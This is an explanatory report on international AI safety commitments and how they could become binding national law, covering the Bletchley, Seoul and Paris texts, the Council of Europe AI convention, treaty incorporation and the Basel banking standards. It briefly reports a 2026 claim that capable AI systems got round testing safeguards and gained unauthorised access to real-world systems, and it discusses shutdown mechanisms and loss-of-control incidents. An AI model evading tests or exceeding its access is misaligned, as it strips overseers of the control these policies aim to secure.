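# Making international AI safety commitments binding and implementing them in national law

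## What has been promised on AI safety, and what makes a promise binding

International AI safety commitments are public promises by governments and AI companies about how they will develop, test and control the most capable AI systems. Most concern frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, which laws often identify by the amount of computation used to train them. A company or other body that trains such a model is called its developer. Governments and developers have made these promises at a series of meetings since late 2023, and almost none of the promises creates a legal duty. If a developer breaks one, other signatories can complain and journalists can write about it, but the promise alone does not allow a regulator to fine the developer.

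Governments have turned international promises into detailed law in other fields, including trade, arms control and the protection of the ozone layer. They usually do this through national parliaments and agencies, because a promise between governments does not by itself change what a company must do. A claim that a promise is "binding" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies whether the promise binds a state or a developer, and whether it does so under international or national law.

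### The promises since 2023

The British government hosted the first summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. On the opening day, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed the Bletchley Declaration, according to *28 countries and the EU sign the "Bletchley Declaration" on AI* (James and Suleiman, 2023). In its best-known passage, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) states that developers of unusually powerful systems have "a particularly strong responsibility for ensuring the safety of these AI systems", and governments "encourage" them to be open about how they plan to measure and reduce dangerous capabilities. No company signed the declaration. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) fairly describes the result as a shared consensus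 on opportunities and risks. Four developers separately agreed to let the British AI Safety Institute test models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not yet given that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

Two days before Bletchley opened, the G7 issued the Hiroshima code, a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. In its eleven points, the G7 asks developers to identify, evaluate and reduce risks throughout a system's life, to report publicly on what their systems can and cannot do, and to share information about incidents.

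Companies first made detailed promises in their own names at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Sixteen of them, including OpenAI, xAI, Samsung Electronics and the Chinese firm Zhipu, accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework explaining how it measures the risks of its models and when a severe risk would be "deemed intolerable", as a UK government press release put it. If a company could not keep the risks below its thresholds, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". This is probably the most demanding promise in any of these texts, although each company sets its own thresholds, with input from its home government "as appropriate". More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's web page for *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). AGORA, an online archive of AI governance documents,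 lists the text as a private-sector proposal that has not been enacted (*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024)).

States also made promises in Seoul. Ten countries and the EU signed the Seoul Declaration, and 27 countries and the EU signed a ministerial statement the next day, according to the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The ministers promised to develop shared thresholds for severe risk, as described in the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024).

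A Paris summit in February 2025 produced a broader statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, which the US and the UK declined to sign (DW, 2025). That statement is a different text from the Paris Declaration of 2026.

A group of mostly middle-sized powers published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) on 21 September 2026. The signatories wrote that capable AI systems had recently got round testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. They asked companies for safety protocols with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation, and governments for common standards and shared reporting of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. The Call consists mostly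 of requests, and its signatories promise little themselves. The Finnish copy lists leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission. A day later, in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, Stanciuc (2026) counted 21 countries and noted that the US, China, the UK, France, Japan and India had not signed.

Seven weeks later, on 9 November 2026, French President Emmanuel Macron hosted the meeting that produced the Paris Declaration on AI safety and security. Governments and companies signed the same text. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It also lists nine companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia.

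Other official copies differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists only six governments, leaving out Japan, Sierra Leone and the UK. It also lists four civil-society groups and ten companies, the tenth being Sakana AI, and notes that the text remains open to new endorsements. The Dutch copy and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) include "verification" among the matters that need immediate results, but the Canadian copy does not. A treaty has an authentic text and a formal record of its parties, so discrepancies like these would need to be resolved.

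The United States, China, Google and Meta are on none of the lists, though Google and Meta had both signed in Seoul. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, still took part in the meeting. The American absence matters most for enforcement, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft all have their headquarters in the US. The US government has the fullest legal power over these companies, but it made no promise in Paris. It had agreed its own voluntary White House Accord with companies in September. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the Declaration is too weak, and Stanciuc pointed out that it contains no shared limits on risk.

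### Obligation, precision and delegation

None of these texts is a treaty, unlike the Council of Europe's 2024 AI convention, but they vary a good deal in how law-like they are. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) introduced the terms many scholars of international relations use to describe such differences. It describes how law-like an arrangement is by three properties, each of which can be strong or weak independently of the others.

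The first is obligation, which means that a rule legally binds states or other actors and subjects their conduct to the procedures and arguments of law. When a state breaks a binding agreement, another can make a legal claim and seek a legal remedy, whereas under a non-binding text it can only appeal to shared norms and apply political pressure. Whether a text is binding depends on what the parties intended. If they have not stated their intent, lawyers infer it from context and form. Signs of a binding text are words of duty, registration with the UN, a date of entry into force, and a requirement of ratification, the formal act by which a state accepts a treaty's duties (signature alone does not do this). The states that signed the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, an East–West accord on security and cooperation, showed that they did not intend it as law by ruling out its registration with the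 UN. A treaty's obligations can be nearly as weak as non-binding commitments. The articles of the International Monetary Fund, for example, require members only to "endeavor" to adopt certain economic policies.

A rule's precision is how clearly it defines the conduct it requires. "Do not drive faster than 50 miles per hour" is precise, while "do not drive recklessly" is vague. Vague standards can work well inside a country because courts and agencies decide case by case what they mean. Few such bodies exist internationally, and Abbott and colleagues observe that the actors a vague norm is meant to govern usually end up interpreting it themselves.

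In AI, phrases such as Bletchley's "context-appropriate transparency" leave almost everything to the developer. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (2025) shows how the Seoul promises could be made more precise. It lists items for a developer to share, including the expected start and end of a training run, the expected computation in floating-point operations, the training data, the capability level the developer expects the model to reach, and the location and main energy source of the computing cluster. An outsider can check whether a developer has shared these items.

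Delegation means giving third parties authority to interpret and apply the rules, settle disputes and sometimes make further rules. The weakest form is a forum where states can negotiate. Monitoring and publicity are stronger, followed by arbitration, and the strongest form is courts that issue binding judgments.

Agreements combine these properties in different ways. The World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property is strong on all three. The 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water is binding and quite precise, but it delegates almost nothing. An arrangement can also become stronger on these properties over time. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer was binding, but most of its substantive language was general or only encouraged action. Two years later, the Montreal Protocol added precise, detailed rules. Lawyers call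 a treaty like the Vienna Convention a framework convention, because it sets principles and institutions and leaves detailed duties to later protocols.

Abbott and colleagues do not argue that more law is always better. Where states dispute the norms and guard their sovereignty, a soft arrangement may be the only one possible, and non-binding declarations sometimes lead to harder agreements. They also concede that nobody can fully operationalise the three dimensions. They designed the scheme mainly for agreements between states, so it fits slightly less well when chief executives sign a text alongside prime ministers.

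### Duties on states and duties on developers

Under international law, a treaty binds the states that ratify it. If France ratified a treaty requiring shutdown mechanisms for AI models, it would owe the other parties a duty to ensure that developers under its authority had them, and it could not use French law as an excuse for failing to do so. The Paris company Mistral would normally have no obligation until the rule gained force in French or European law. A national statute, by contrast, binds the developer but creates no duty towards other countries, and it lasts until a later parliament repeals it.

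The Paris Declaration contains promises by both policy makers and developers. Policy makers commit to offer whistleblowers secure and confidential channels, and they "recognize the need" for legal frameworks that settle who is responsible for large-scale damage. Developers commit to disclose the capabilities, limitations and known risks of their models. All signatories commit to comply strictly with safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities", under those authorities' oversight and with independent third-party evaluation.

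That joint promise sounds the firmest, but it depends wholly on national law. It makes a difference only for standards that an authority has recognised without making them mandatory. Developers must already follow mandatory standards, and they have nothing to comply with where no authority has adopted any standard.

### Compliance and effectiveness

Compliance is conduct that matches a commitment, whatever the reason for it. Effectiveness is the change in conduct or outcomes that the commitment caused. A commitment can have full compliance and no effect. Abbott and colleagues imagine drivers who normally do 50 miles per hour. All of them would comply with a speed limit of 55 without changing their speed, while the vaguer instruction "drive slowly" might bring them down to 40, if they took it to mean ten below their usual speed. The definition of legalization leaves out whether states obey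 so that researchers can still ask whether more law-like rules work better.

The Seoul commitments are a real example of this problem. Companies promised to publish safety frameworks "where they have not done so already", but Anthropic and OpenAI had published theirs in 2023, months before the summit, so their compliance is not evidence that Seoul changed anything. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies that had published such policies by December 2025. Pressure from customers or the prospect of legislation could explain even the policies published after Seoul. Crediting the summit would require a reasonable estimate of what each company would have done without it.

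### Three clauses of the Paris Declaration

The three dimensions apply to single clauses as well as to whole agreements. Every clause of the Paris Declaration scores low on obligation in the strict sense. The text has no provision for ratification or entry into force. The Dutch government files it as a diplomatic statement and the Élysée as a press release. Unlike the Helsinki states, its signatories did not expressly deny a legal intent, and lawyers usually presume that significant agreements between states are binding unless the parties indicate otherwise. But the form, the mixed group of signatories and most of the verbs point to a political text. The clauses differ in how firmly they are worded.

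| Clause | Who promises | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown mechanisms | Developers | No legal duty; firm wording | Moderate | None |
| Independent evaluation | Developers | No legal duty; conditional wording | Very low | Slight: outside evaluators without powers |
| Incident sharing | All signatories | No legal duty; mostly hortatory wording | Low | None; a mechanism to explore |

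**Shutdown mechanisms.** Developers "commit to implement fail-safe mechanisms to shut down model operations within their control". The wording is firm, with no qualifier such as "where appropriate". The clause also specifies that it covers training and internal use, which matters because a model can do damage inside a company before any customer sees it. But it sets no deadline, test or maximum time for a shutdown, and does not specify who may order one. The examples in brackets are "restrictions, pauses or shutdowns", so a developer could argue that restricting a model is enough.

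The phrase "within their control" narrows the clause further. Mistral and Black Forest Labs release some models as open weights, files that anyone can download and run, and no developer can switch off a copy on somebody else's computer. For models on its own servers, a developer that can cut the power may already comply without changing anything, but nobody outside the company has authority to check.

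**Independent evaluation.** The promise is to support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". The reference to existing arrangements weakens the promise most, because a developer that leaves its arrangements unchanged can claim to have kept it. The clause is close to the lowest grade of precision on Abbott and colleagues' scale, at which it is impossible to determine whether conduct complies. It gives outside evaluators a role but does not specify who certifies them, how much access they receive, or what happens if they find a danger.

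In September, by contrast, Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway had all signed the Call for Control, which included "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and evaluators with "sufficient access to assess risks". A likely explanation is that the Declaration needed signatures from several companies and the Call needed none, though the published texts do not settle this.

The part on incident sharing begins by stating that policy makers, researchers and developers "are committed to" information sharing, reporting and early warning. The operative sentence is much weaker, because in it the signatories only "recognize the value" of strengthening existing reporting arrangements and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would be useful and how much it should cover. The text names the kinds of event to be shared, chiefly serious cyber incidents and "AI control incidents", and the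 channels, which run between companies and governments, between governments, and between companies. It does not define "serious" or set a time limit, and the signatories still hope to agree on a common classification of incidents. It would therefore be hard to accuse a company of a breach even if it reported nothing for a year.

### From promise to enforceable duty

The shutdown clause comes closest of the three to something a legislature could use. If the signatory governments wanted it kept even when that costs a developer money, the promise would be the first of six linked steps.

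The next step is a national legal duty. A parliament or agency would have to specify what the mechanism must be able to stop, how quickly, and which models the duty covers, perhaps through a compute threshold (an amount of training computation above which legal duties apply). The authority would then need information from developers' reports, tests of the mechanism, incident notices and employees. Someone other than the developer would review that information against the duty, and governments would check whether their counterparts had legislated at all.

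Penalties depend on who is at fault. National law can fine a developer or keep its model off the market. A state that signs a commitment but passes no law to implement it faces only what other states are willing to do, which under a non-binding text means political pressure. The rules also need a way to change without a new round of summits, because a shutdown test written for a model in one data centre may miss an AI agent that operates across several companies' computers.

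Real cases do not always follow this order. The Paris signatories have agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository for them. They have therefore made a start on information before most of the duties exist. A repository can show that one developer tests its shutdown mechanism and another does not, but it gives no authority the power to make the second developer start testing.

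## How a treaty becomes national law

A parliament can pass an ordinary statute that requires developers to test their shutdown mechanisms, and a treaty can oblige the country to keep that statute in force. A treaty goes through five steps from its first draft to a rule that a national court will apply, and treaties often stall for years between steps.

Governments first negotiate a text, and those that support it sign it. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which codifies most of these rules, signing creates only a duty not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose, and a state can end that duty by making clear that it will not join. A state accepts the main duties by ratifying the treaty, and many constitutions require some form of parliamentary approval first. The treaty starts to bind the states that have ratified it when it enters into force, which happens once a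 condition in its text is met, usually a minimum number of ratifications. The last step is incorporation, which gives the rules force in a state's own legal system.

### Direct application and legislation

Countries differ most in how they make a treaty part of domestic law. In the Netherlands, which has what lawyers call a monist system, a treaty provision specific enough to bind everyone has legal force once the government has published it, and courts must set aside any statute that conflicts with it. In dualist systems, such as the British one, a treaty changes nothing in domestic law until parliament legislates. The difference matters less for AI than it might seem, because a vaguely worded commitment needs a statute in either system. A Dutch court could perhaps apply a treaty rule that developers must be able to halt any training run within an hour, but it could do very little with a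 rule that states must "promote" shutdown mechanisms.

British ministers negotiate and ratify treaties, and Parliament's role in ratification is mostly limited to objecting. Under the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010, the government must lay a treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days. The House of Commons can delay ratification indefinitely by repeatedly voting against it, but the government may go ahead if nobody forces a vote. Parliament must pass a separate Act to place duties on companies. The government usually waits for that Act before it ratifies, so that the country is not in breach of the treaty from the start.

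The American system is a hybrid. The Constitution makes treaties part of the supreme law of the land, but a president may ratify one only with the consent of two-thirds of the senators present, so 34 of the 100 senators can always block it. Presidents therefore conclude most international agreements as executive agreements, which do not need that vote. Some rest on a law passed by simple majorities in both houses of Congress, and others on the president's own constitutional powers. Either kind can bind the United States internationally, but an agreement that rests on presidential powers alone gives the government little authority over private companies, and a later president can usually end it without anyone else's approval.

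Even a treaty that the Senate has approved may have no effect in court. In 2004 the International Court of Justice found that the US had failed to tell 51 Mexican prisoners of their right to consular help, and that American courts had to review their convictions and sentences. One of the prisoners, José Medellín, asked the Texas courts for that review, and President George W. Bush instructed state courts to comply with the judgment. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court sided with Texas by six votes to three, and Texas executed Medellín that August. The majority accepted that the US had an international obligation but held that the relevant treaties were not self-executing, meaning that judges could not apply them without an Act of Congress. In the UN Charter, for instance, each member state "undertakes" to comply with the international court's decisions, which the majority read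 as a promise of future political action. The majority also held that the president could not turn such a treaty into domestic law alone.

An AI treaty in which states "undertake to ensure" independent evaluation of frontier models would very probably be read the same way. The US would be obligated to its treaty partners to ensure the evaluations, but an American developer could refuse them until Congress passed a law requiring them.

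The European Union can conclude treaties in its own name. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, decides whether to do so, in most important cases after the European Parliament has consented. The treaty then binds the EU's institutions and all 27 member states, and no national parliament has to ratify it if the subject falls wholly within the EU's powers. EU courts can apply a provision directly if it is clear and does not depend on further measures. Here too, most of the provisions governments have so far been willing to write about AI do not meet these conditions.

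### A treaty duty to legislate

A treaty can itself require its parties to pass national laws. Perhaps the best-known clause of this kind is Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has been in force since 1997. It requires each party to prohibit people and companies on its territory from doing anything the convention forbids states to do, make violations a crime, and apply that criminal law to its own nationals abroad. Each party must also set up a national authority and tell the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers the treaty, what laws it has passed.

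Many parties ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention but did not then pass laws to implement it. By the OPCW's count, only about a third of the parties had laws covering all the key areas in 2003. Britain passed its Chemical Weapons Act in 1996, before ratifying. The US ratified in April 1997, but Congress did not pass the implementing law until October 1998. For those eighteen months, the government was required to give other parties information about its chemical industry but lacked full legal power to collect it.

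The parties adopted an action plan that October. It asked each state without adequate laws to set out steps and dates for passing them, with a target of November 2005. OPCW staff offered help with drafting and reported regularly on progress, but there were no penalties. The share of parties with laws in all the key areas reached roughly 45% by 2008 and roughly 60% in the early 2020s, when the convention had 193 parties. Nearly all of them had a national authority by then. The OPCW's checklist has changed slightly over time, so the two percentages are only loosely comparable.

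The action plan's share of the rise is hard to determine because UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in April 2004, also pushed governments to legislate. It ordered every state to pass laws to keep chemical, biological and nuclear weapons from non-state groups. Many of the states that still lack full legislation have little chemical industry, so the gap is less dangerous than the raw count suggests. Frontier AI development is even more concentrated than the chemical industry. A handful of national statutes would cover nearly all developers, but a treaty would achieve little if either the United States or China failed to pass one.

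### The Council of Europe AI convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law for signature on 5 September 2024. The convention is a binding treaty, but its terms are general. It sets out principles such as transparency and accountability, and requires parties to assess and reduce risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Its implementation clause is much looser than Article VII, requiring parties to "adopt or maintain appropriate legislative, administrative or other measures" to give effect to the convention. The words "or maintain" allow a state to rely on existing laws, and the convention does not require states to create criminal penalties.

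The Council of Europe's AI convention can enter into force only after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe member states, have ratified it. A waiting period of at least three months follows. On 23 October 2026, the Dutch government's Treaty Database page *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU. Even if four more signatories had ratified the next day, the convention could not have entered into force before 1 February 2027.

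The EU took twenty months to ratify the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence after signing it. The Parliament gave its consent on 11 March 2026 (European Parliament, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, 2026), and the member states' governments approved the treaty on 21 April in *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (Council of the European Union, 2026). The EU completed the ratification on 15 May at a ministerial meeting in Chișinău, Moldova (Council of Europe, 2026).

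The EU's ratification, the first, counts towards the five required but not towards the three that must come from Council of Europe members, because the EU is not a member. All 27 EU countries belong to the Council, but the EU regards the convention as falling within its exclusive powers, and the decision concludes that "only the Union should become a party". Unless that position changes, the three ratifications must come from the Council's other 19 members. Fifteen of them have signed, including the UK, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine.

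The EU wants 27 votes in the Conference of the Parties, the body that will consider amendments to the convention and recommend how to interpret it. If the EU doesn't get them, the Council of the European Union wants the Commission to propose that the member states join the convention as well.

The convention applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other private activity, including most of what a frontier developer does, Article 3(1)(b) lets each party either apply the convention's principles and obligations to private actors or address the risks through "other appropriate measures". Each party must declare which option it has chosen. During the negotiations, the US reportedly pressed for lighter obligations on the private sector.

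The Treaty Database records three declarations. Norway will apply the obligations to private actors. Ukraine will instead take other appropriate measures, which it did not specify. The EU will apply the obligations to private actors "placing on the market, making available and using" AI systems in the EU through its AI Act, the 2024 regulation that already governs AI products there. A party that chooses other measures, as Ukraine did, must still do something about private developers, but another party would struggle to prove that it had done too little.

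**Exemptions.** The convention does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, provided these activities respect international law. The Council of the European Union has told the Commission not to discuss such activities in the Conference of the Parties. An exemption that matters at least as much for frontier models covers research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could itself interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The convention might therefore never apply to a developer that trains a dangerous model and uses it only inside the company. The non-binding Paris Declaration expressly covers that situation in its shutdown clause.

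**Effect in the EU.** The EU adopted the AI Act in June 2024, three months before it signed the convention. Under its decision to ratify, the EU will implement the convention "exclusively" through the Act and other EU law. The decision also notes that the convention's provisions and the Act largely coincide, so the EU can comply from the first day without changing any company's conduct.

In theory the convention could still stop the EU from weakening its law later, but its language is too general to do this reliably. In the summer of 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's obligations for high-risk systems by 16 months, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). The convention was not in force, but even if it had been, the delay would not have breached any deadline in it. The convention may have its main effect in states with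 no AI law of their own, which would have more to do after ratifying.

### The dispute over a new treaty

Some governments want a different treaty because the European convention leaves out many of people's concerns about frontier models. Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the UN General Assembly on 26 September 2026 that states should explore "the idea of a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards" (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*). Later protocols would set out its detailed duties. Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, also called for a common international legal framework.

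Balakrishnan's case rests on risks that cross borders: loss of control over autonomous systems, rogue actors using them to make weapons, and political and economic disruption. Balakrishnan wants rigorous testing before deployment, limits on what autonomous systems may do, and ways to intervene when they misbehave. An international body might set common technical standards, as the International Telecommunication Union does for telecoms and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does for nuclear technology. Balakrishnan does not want to halt development and told the UN that it was too late to do so, given superpower rivalry and the money at stake. In IANS's *Singapore urges UN convention on AI risks* (2026), Balakrishnan cites the treaties on climate change and the law of the sea as examples of what the UN can do. The US has never ratified the law of the sea treaty, which makes it an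 awkward precedent.

Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call*, argue that technology executives' warnings make urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI necessary. A discussion paper, *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, proposes that states swiftly adopt a convention, with protocols for the most urgent problems. Its main criticism of the UN process and the AI summits is that they do not seem on track to handle the hardest tasks, such as detecting or preventing the development of unacceptably dangerous systems. Villalobos and Maas (2024), in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, compare a single framework convention with the more traditional approach of separate treaties on separate issues.

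McBride and Thierer (2025), in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, argue that the US should not accept binding constraints. They doubt that countries can agree on what a "safe" or "aligned" system is, since people within a single country do not agree. They also fear that a treaty limiting what AI systems can do would restrict speech protected by the US Constitution. Their objection is strong against broad instruments like the European convention. It is weaker against a treaty that requires states to report AI incidents to each other, or requires developers to prove that they can shut a model down, because neither requirement depends on a shared theory of alignment. Singapore's "clear limits" on autonomous systems would fall somewhere in between.

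McBride and Thierer's argument about verification is harder to answer. Nuclear weapons need components that are scarce, costly or difficult to move, so inspectors know what to look for. To check an AI treaty, they argue, states would probably need deep access to models, training data and proprietary code, which neither companies nor governments would grant to a rival. They point out that companies had refused early access even to the first AI safety institutes. That evidence is now somewhat dated, since Tanner and colleagues report that by May 2026 five developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI) had agreed to pre-deployment evaluation by an American government centre. But those agreements do not commit the companies to admitting Chinese inspectors.

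The remaining objection is that states cheat. McBride and Thierer hold that global AI agreements "will never bind illiberal nations", which would use American restraint to catch up or race ahead. "Never" is too strong, since China ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention and has accepted inspections under it. But Syria joined the same convention in 2013 and kept using chemical weapons.

In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (2026), Martin and Kelly take the opposite view of the incentives, arguing that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both the US and China. Their second essay, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026), adds that states can constrain development and deployment in ways that allow verification, reporting and independent audit. The first claim depends heavily on the second, because restraint makes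 much less sense for a government that cannot check whether the other side is also restraining itself.

The two sides disagree mainly about whether governments can check frontier AI without exposing their companies' secrets, which is partly a technical question. Until it is settled, the best candidates for a treaty are duties that outsiders can easily check, such as passing a particular law. This kind of treaty could give legislators in several countries a common text and a deadline, though it would not stop a government from building a dangerous model in secret.

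### The United States and China

Neither the US nor China is close to joining such a treaty. Roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers is in the US and 15% is in China, according to UN scientific panel figures that Tanner and colleagues cite. A treaty without them would leave most frontier development outside its parties' territory, though the parties could still regulate the models sold in their own markets.

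The US signed the Council of Europe convention in September 2024, under President Biden, but had not ratified it by October 2026. President Trump's administration prefers voluntary arrangements at home as well. An executive order of 2 June 2026 invites developers to give the government up to 30 days of access to certain frontier models before release, and states that it does not impose mandatory licensing. At the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva that July, the US took part only at working level, and its representative emphasised adoption and growth.

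China has been keener on new institutions. According to a Völkerrechtsblog essay that calls for an AI counterpart to the IAEA, China became the first major power to formally propose an intergovernmental AI organisation in July 2025. A year later 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which will probably have its headquarters in Shanghai. Chinese officials present it as a platform for cooperation on innovation, so it is unclear whether it will ever set safety duties. China has not signed the Council of Europe convention.

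U.S. and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, although Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, calls talks held in September 2026 the two governments' first AI dialogue. Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails at the time of the September talks. After a summit in Washington later that week, the White House announced a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using the administration's preferred name for AI, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that both governments confirmed the channel. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had made clear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would tell the other.

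Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump warned that regulating AI could hamper innovation, while Xi called for humans to keep control of the technology, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). A news aggregator's report, BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), says they agreed to establish minimum guardrails, but it gives no terms that either country could ratify or incorporate into national law.

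The incident channel is the most concrete result so far, and it does not need a treaty. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963 through a memorandum, without a Senate vote, and a president can do the same with Beijing. But the government can pass on only the incidents it knows about. The channel would not give it the power to make American developers report a loss of control, so Congress would have to create that duty by statute.

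## How voluntary standards become national law without a treaty

Countries can end up with very similar laws without signing a treaty. Regulators from several countries first agree on a non-binding written standard, which lawyers call soft law. Each government then copies the standard into its own statutes or passes a law that refers to it, which makes the rule binding on companies under national law. In the best-developed cases, an outside team later compares the national texts with the original and publishes the differences.

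Writing voluntary standards into national law suits frontier AI in some ways. It avoids the two-thirds vote that a treaty needs in the US Senate, and a country can legislate before its neighbours are ready. But a government that adopts only the parts it likes breaches no duty under international law, so the result depends heavily on whether anyone checks national laws against the standards and whether a country faces consequences for falling short.

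### Bank capital rules

Banking has the longest experience of turning voluntary standards into national law. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and regulators, has written standards for banks since the 1970s, though under its charter its decisions have no legal force. Its most important standards concern capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs a bank's losses before depositors or taxpayers have to. Under the first accord, in 1988, a bank needed capital worth at least 8% of its risk-weighted assets, a total that counts an ordinary business loan in full and a rich country's government bond at zero. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Committee agreed a stricter version, Basel III. By 2015, all 27 member jurisdictions had issued final rules implementing Basel III's capital requirements.

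Fear of losing business explains part of that record. In January 1987, American and British regulators agreed on a common capital rule, which they could have applied to foreign banks in New York and London. Japan, whose banks were expanding fast with little capital, joined the wider Basel accord the following year. Thomas Oatley and Robert Nabors argued in *Redistributive Cooperation* (1998) that American politicians wanted the accord largely to shift costs onto Japanese competitors. If they are right, Basel succeeded less because other countries found the standard persuasive than because every large bank needed access to the American and British markets.

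A country can claim to have adopted Basel III but leave out the expensive parts. The Basel Committee therefore began its Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme in 2012. A team of regulators from other member countries reviews the national rules and lists every departure from the Basel text. The team uses data from the country's banks to estimate how much each departure changes their capital ratios. It then grades each component, and the rules as a whole, as compliant, largely compliant, materially non-compliant or non-compliant. The Committee publishes the report with the country's reply.

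Japan, Switzerland, China, Brazil, Australia and Canada received the top grade for their capital rules between 2012 and 2014. In December 2014 the Committee graded the United States largely compliant and the European Union materially non-compliant. The US weaknesses included its treatment of securitised loans. The EU received its lowest mark for its rules on derivatives. Basel III requires banks to hold capital against the risk that the other party to a derivative becomes less creditworthy, but EU law exempts contracts with most non-financial companies and with governments. The EU also allowed banks to hold less capital against loans to small firms.

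The programme led regulators to correct many small departures, often before publication. Regulators in China, Switzerland and Brazil amended their rules during the assessments, and the assessors took the changes into account. The EU kept its larger departures. It widened the discount for small-firm loans in 2019 and left the derivatives exemption in place when it revised its banking law in 2024. Publicity seems to have led governments to correct departures that were oversights or easy to fix, but not those they had chosen on purpose.

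Even when countries adopt the same text, banks may apply it differently. In 2013 the Basel Committee asked 32 large banks to assess the same hypothetical loans with their own internal risk models. For some outliers, the differences could move a reported capital ratio of 10% up or down by as much as two percentage points. The Basel standards also apply only to internationally active banks, so the US could relax its liquidity rules for many domestic banks in 2019 without departing from the standards. Those banks included Silicon Valley Bank, which collapsed in March 2023.

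### The Seoul promises in statute

Frontier AI has no equivalent of the Basel banking standards. The closest thing is the set of commitments AI companies made in Seoul, from which a legislature could take three duties: publish a safety framework, set risk thresholds, and stop developing or deploying a model if its risks cannot be kept below those thresholds.

Seoul's influence on the laws that followed is easy to overstate. EU negotiators had settled the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models by December 2023, so only the Code of Practice that fills in those rules could have drawn on Seoul. The other three laws, in California, New York and South Korea, take their compute threshold from President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the threshold remains in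 all three laws. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) had already described the figure as an emerging standard for extra scrutiny.

| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | South Korea AI Basic Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duties apply from | August 2025 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2026 |
| Who is covered | Providers of general-purpose models on the EU market | Frontier developers; fullest duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Much as in California | Operators of systems that meet the compute threshold and further conditions |
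| Compute threshold | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| Safety framework | Code: written framework, given to the EU's AI Office | Developer must publish one and follow it | Developer must publish one and follow it | Risk-management system, with results sent to the science ministry |
| Testing | Act: evaluation, including adversarial tests. Code: outside evaluators, with exceptions | No prescribed tests; summaries of risk assessments published | No prescribed tests | Risk assessment over the system's life; no prescribed tests |
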